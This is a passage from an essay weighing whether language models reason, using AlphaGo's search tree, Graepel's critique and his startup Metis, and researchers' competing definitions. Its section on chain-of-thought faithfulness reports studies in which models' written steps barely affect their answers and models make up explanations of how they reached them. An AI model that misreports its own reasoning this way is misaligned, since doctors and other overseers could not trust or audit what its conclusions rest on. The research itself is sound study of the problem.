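This exchange narrows the claim in the essay's title. If people count as reasoners once they have pen and paper, the title applies only to a language model working without tools, and developers rarely run the strongest models that way on hard problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could run code, exchange messages and look things up. Graepel's remaining argument is that the record should determine the conclusion. AlphaGo had to choose its moves by visit count, whereas a language model can ignore its own notes.

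Other users responded to the pen-and-paper answer. One pointed out that writing extends working memory and so lets a person reason about more material, but doesn't create the ability to reason. That user added that the notes do give others something to inspect. Another asked whether Graepel was building a model that would reason better internally than people or current models do. Graepel had not answered by 4 October, when 机器之心 published its account.

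Another critic considered the debate pointless, because language models already do so many things well that it is either laughable or irrelevant to deny they reason. Graepel responded by asking whether they are reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they have produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide on a medical treatment. The critic conceded that the answer to all three was still no, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods and expected them to improve. Graepel thinks the architecture has to change.

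### Definitions of reasoning

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines it as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. LeCun thinks reasoning requires search, and Graepel thinks it requires explicit beliefs that a system revises as evidence comes in. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would rather talk about what the models can do than about how they do it.

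| Criterion | AlphaGo | Language model writing a chain of thought | Person without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| steps follow logically | no, it averages estimates | sometimes | sometimes |
| searches among alternatives | yes, in a stored tree | partly, without a stored tree | partly |
| keeps explicit beliefs | only about the moves it searched | only if it writes them down and uses them | no |
| applies an algorithm reliably | yes | less reliably as the procedure gets longer | less reliably as the procedure gets longer |
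| solves hard problems | yes, in Go | yes, in several fields | yes |

None of these criteria puts AlphaGo and an unaided person on one side and a language model on the other, which supports Duvenaud's objection.

LeCun's criterion also has problems. Adding two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a long series of correct steps but no search, since the next step is always known. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by trying every possible game searches perfectly, but few people would say it reasons.

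AlphaGo doesn't meet the logical definition, because it chose move 37 based on averages of estimates that don't follow logically from one another. A finished Lean proof meets the definition completely, but the definition covers only the proof, not how its author found it. Graepel's criterion concerns the process and whether an outsider can audit it.

Quanta Magazine also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The magazine applies his warning to "thinking tokens" and "chains of thought", but it applies equally to Graepel's "System 2". If AlphaGo's search were called G0034, a reader of the code would find a function that chooses which branch to examine next,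 adds up evaluations and returns the most-visited move. Like a person deliberating, it compares options and favors a different move when it finds a refutation, but it can't detect that its evaluations are unreliable or request information that isn't on the board.

### Was AlphaGo's tree an explanation?

AlphaGo's search tree accurately recorded how it chose its moves. The program played the most-visited move, so the visit counts determined its choice. An engineer could look up how often the search had tried a move, how the evaluations had changed, and which replies the program predicted.

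But the tree couldn't explain the evaluations, because they came from networks with millions of weights. If the value network rated a position at +0.4, the tree didn't show why. Aja Huang had two tentative explanations of AlphaGo's mistake over the wedge in game 4. The search may have stopped short of the refutation, or the value network may have misjudged the positions. In Graepel's medical example, the first corresponds to a fault in the inference and the second to a fault in the evidence. Graepel wants a system whose record lets people tell the two apart, and AlphaGo's tree evidently hadn't settled the question for Huang, who helped build it.

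The tree is also an imperfect list of beliefs. A move's visit count reflects both how good the move looked and how likely a human was to play it. A move with no visits might be bad, or the search might not have reached it. These statistics don't distinguish Graepel's categories of "ruled out" and "open".

A language model also has a record, which is the text so far. The program computes the probabilities for the next token from that text, so anyone with the model and the text can reproduce its state, apart from rounding. But the text contains hypotheses and degrees of confidence only if the model writes them down, and the network's internal numbers, which combine the earlier steps into the next one, are very hard to interpret. AlphaGo did its combining with simple arithmetic outside the networks. Critics who say that language models keep no explicit beliefs are therefore pointing to a real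 difference, but one of degree. Both systems rely on judgments nobody can read, though more of AlphaGo's computation could be inspected.

### Knowledge and its use

AlphaGo separated knowledge from reasoning to the extent that its networks and its search were different programs. DeepMind could remove the value network or change the source of the priors without changing the rest of the system.

Graepel goes further in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026), saying that people should be able to look at a system's knowledge, edit it and control who has access to it. Nobody could do that with AlphaGo's knowledge of Go. KataGo's developers likewise had no entry about rings of stones to correct, so they could only retrain the network.

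Later programs became stronger by mixing knowledge and reasoning further. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, so some of what those searches worked out ended up in its weights. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned to look a few moves ahead internally. Graepel calls the mixing of everything in the weights the "original sin" of the transformer. In games, however, this mixing was a large part of how networks improved, and a system that keeps knowledge and reasoning strictly apart might lose some of that gain.

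The claim that a chain of thought only lengthens the intuition depends on a similar division. Graepel is right that one process writes both the chain and the answer, but that process might still be able to deliberate. The board-game model of Schultz and colleagues wrote out whole minimax trees by ordinary next-token prediction. AlphaGo's search also used the same networks repeatedly, and it was more than a longer intuition because a fixed rule compared their outputs.

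Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defends a more sweeping version of Graepel's view. Perc describes language models as systems that complete patterns at random and can be modeled as walks on a graph of linguistic transitions, and denies that they form beliefs or models of the world. The graph description is correct, since every possible text is a point on the graph and each next token leads to another point. But it fits any program that writes text one token at a time, including one that computes a minimax tree before choosing each token. It doesn't specify how the program calculates the probability of each step, and any model of the world would have to be in that calculation. Perc is also concerned that fluent text gives people a feeling of knowing without the work of judging. That concern is about readers, and it would matter even if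 the models reasoned well.

### What a chain of thought records

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. There is no strong reason to expect chains to be faithful. R1-Zero's rewards, for example, ignored the individual steps, so a chain that helped the model get the answer earned the reward whether or not it was faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains.

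In 2025 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley tested how much individual steps matter when leading open-source reasoning models answer benchmark math questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely hurt the models' performance.

This result is weaker evidence against the idea that the models reason than it first appears. Suppose a model solves an equation and then checks the solution by substituting it back. If the solution was right, deleting the check doesn't change the answer, but the check would have been useful if the solution had been wrong. Similarly, if a model solves a problem by two methods, deleting either one can leave the answer unchanged. Part of AlphaGo's search could also be removed without changing its move. In the earlier example with three moves, a search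 of 500 simulations instead of 1,000 would still give the best move most of the visits, so the program would play the same move.

Reasoning steps that barely affect the answer are a problem for anyone who wants to audit it. If a chain of thought has 100 steps and 30 to 60 of them made almost no difference, a reader can't tell from the text which ones the answer depended on. Finding out takes an experiment on the model.

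In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. When the researchers trained a model only on correct steps, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning steps.

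The dots can help because the network runs once for every token, and later tokens can use the internal numbers computed at earlier ones. Extra tokens therefore give the model more computation even if they carry no meaning. This shows that a model can do useful work that its text doesn't describe, but not that all chains of thought work this way. A model that must carry an intermediate result through a long calculation may well depend on the digits it has written.

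The experiments cover fairly small or open models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings may not carry over to the newest products. This secrecy also weakens the companies' case. Bubeck said anyone could look at the chain of thought for one OpenAI proof, but OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of its coding agent.

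The charge that models make up explanations has the best evidence of the three, but a model can reason and then misreport how, so the charge concerns only whether to trust the explanation. Mathematicians' published proofs also usually leave out the wrong turns and the order in which the ideas came. That rarely matters, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. But a doctor often can't verify a model's diagnosis on the spot and needs to know what it rests on, so an invented explanation could do real harm.

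### What the results settle

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proofs from the following autumn went further. These results refute the claim that language models can't reach conclusions that require long, valid arguments.

Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, attribute part of many models' success to ordinary software that guides them and verifies their output. This explains the success of systems that rely on Lean, but not the unit distance proof if Bubeck's account is right. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck about Lean, he said the model reasons as a person would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

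Kambhampati has another explanation for models that work alone. He thinks they perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought makes useful fragments of the training text more likely to come up, as mumbling can jog one's memory. For an open problem, though, the training text contained no finished solution, so the model had to combine fragments in a way that was both new and correct. If that counts as retrieval, it is hard to say how, on a single problem, retrieval would differ from reasoning.

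Across many problems, a system that relies on retrieval should do worse as the problems get further from its training examples. Some research has found this. Mitchell's team reported that reasoning models scored well on a set of visual analogy puzzles partly by using superficial shortcuts. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple tasks once they required enough steps, and Linzen's laboratory published similar results. Bubeck says the Apple findings are wrong, blames a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

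A system can fail at simple tasks and still have a System 2 in Graepel's sense. KataGo has an explicit tree search, yet it can miss a threat to a ring of stones that amateurs can see. Such failures are evidence that a system is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, whether it uses a tree or a chain of thought.

Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations AlphaFold uses, but its predictions seem to work. She still wants models to get "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust them in fields where answers are hard to check. Graepel's three questions to his critic were about those fields and did not dispute the mathematical results. They are also the hardest questions to answer about his own system, because it is difficult to show that a system is reliable where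 nobody can verify its answers.

### Other readings of AlphaGo

Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence to combine the world models in Gemini, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialized tools such as AlphaFold. He agrees with Graepel that AlphaGo's search could improve language models. But he intends to build it into a large general model, and he writes that the latest Gemini models already use some of the techniques, though he doesn't name them.

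Hassabis also describes an "AI co-scientist" in which agents debate hypotheses, which is close to what Graepel wants a reasoning system to do. In a test at Imperial College London, it analyzed decades of literature and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had spent years developing and testing. This is some evidence that language models can propose good scientific explanations, but weaker evidence that they can judge them, because the researchers already had experimental support for the hypothesis.

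Dean considers AlphaGo less exceptional. She largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who calls it "a very, very simple program" in the documentary about the match. Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and tree search already existed. The new idea was to put learned networks into the search, and the rest was scale and careful engineering. On this reading, AlphaGo is weak support for the view that machine reasoning needs a radically new design, since its breakthrough came from combining known methods.

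Dean also disagrees with Hassabis about which later systems descend from AlphaGo. He presents AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve as part of its legacy, while she sees no conceptual inheritance in either, or in the programming system AlphaCode. She is right that AlphaEvolve's mechanism does not come from AlphaGo, but the two share the broader idea of a learned model that proposes candidates and a program that selects among them.

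She does accept some descendants, including MuZero's work on YouTube video compression and on memory allocation inside chips, each with a gain of about 4%. More specialized versions of the approach improved results by 5–30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. In these cases a program can score the result, as it can score a finished game of Go by the rules.

The readings also differ on whether AlphaGo was creative. Lee Sedol said he had thought AlphaGo worked by probability calculation, but move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." It did work by probability calculation, and it found a sound move that human players would almost never have considered. Budd and Scarfe's phrase about guided random sampling, in their essay on machine creativity, wrongly makes such a move sound like luck.

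Hassabis calls move 37 a glimpse of creativity, but says true invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo's method wouldn't work for that without a way to score depth and elegance, which no one has devised.

### Graepel's alternative

Graepel's startup, Metis Reasoning, launched publicly on 19 October 2026, about two weeks after the essay, and is reportedly raising a large investment round. Butcher quotes him describing its approach as "a generalisation of AlphaGo" for open-ended problems in science, medicine and robotics. It combines neural networks, which interpret language and images, with an explicit store of knowledge and a structured reasoning process. This is close to what Duvenaud guessed Graepel was planning.

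Graepel acknowledges that AlphaGo is hard to generalize because, outside games, a system has only partial information about its situation and its actions can have unpredictable results. In his design, the referee fills much of the role that the value network had in AlphaGo by measuring how much uncertainty each action removes.

One standard way to measure this uses bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If four diagnoses are equally likely, there are 2 bits of uncertainty. A test that narrows them to two always removes 1 bit, while a test that only confirms or excludes one diagnosis removes 0.81 bits on average. The referee would sensibly prefer the first test.

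Now suppose the language model misreads a test report and puts 97% on a wrong diagnosis and 1% on each of the others. The remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits, so the mistake has removed 1.76 bits, more than either real test. Graepel's rule that beliefs may change only when the evidence supports it is meant to prevent this. But something has to decide whether the evidence supports a change, and he gives language models part of that job. If the referee relies on their judgment, it can go wrong as learned scorers do, and the explicit record will then contain a confident error with a note of its source. People could at least find the note and correct the error, which is an advantage over a network's weights.

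Graepel told Butcher that more scaling "will never give you an auditable reasoning trace" that people can trust, and that his kind of system could eventually replace all existing AI systems. Metis has a prototype that he says can reason about scientific problems at PhD level. The scientists who have tried it have links to the founders' biotechnology ventures, and the company has published no independent benchmarks. Graepel expects a version for outside testing between January and April 2027.

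Outside testers could then change one entry in the system's record and see whether the conclusions that depend on it change and the others stay the same. Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on chains of thought.
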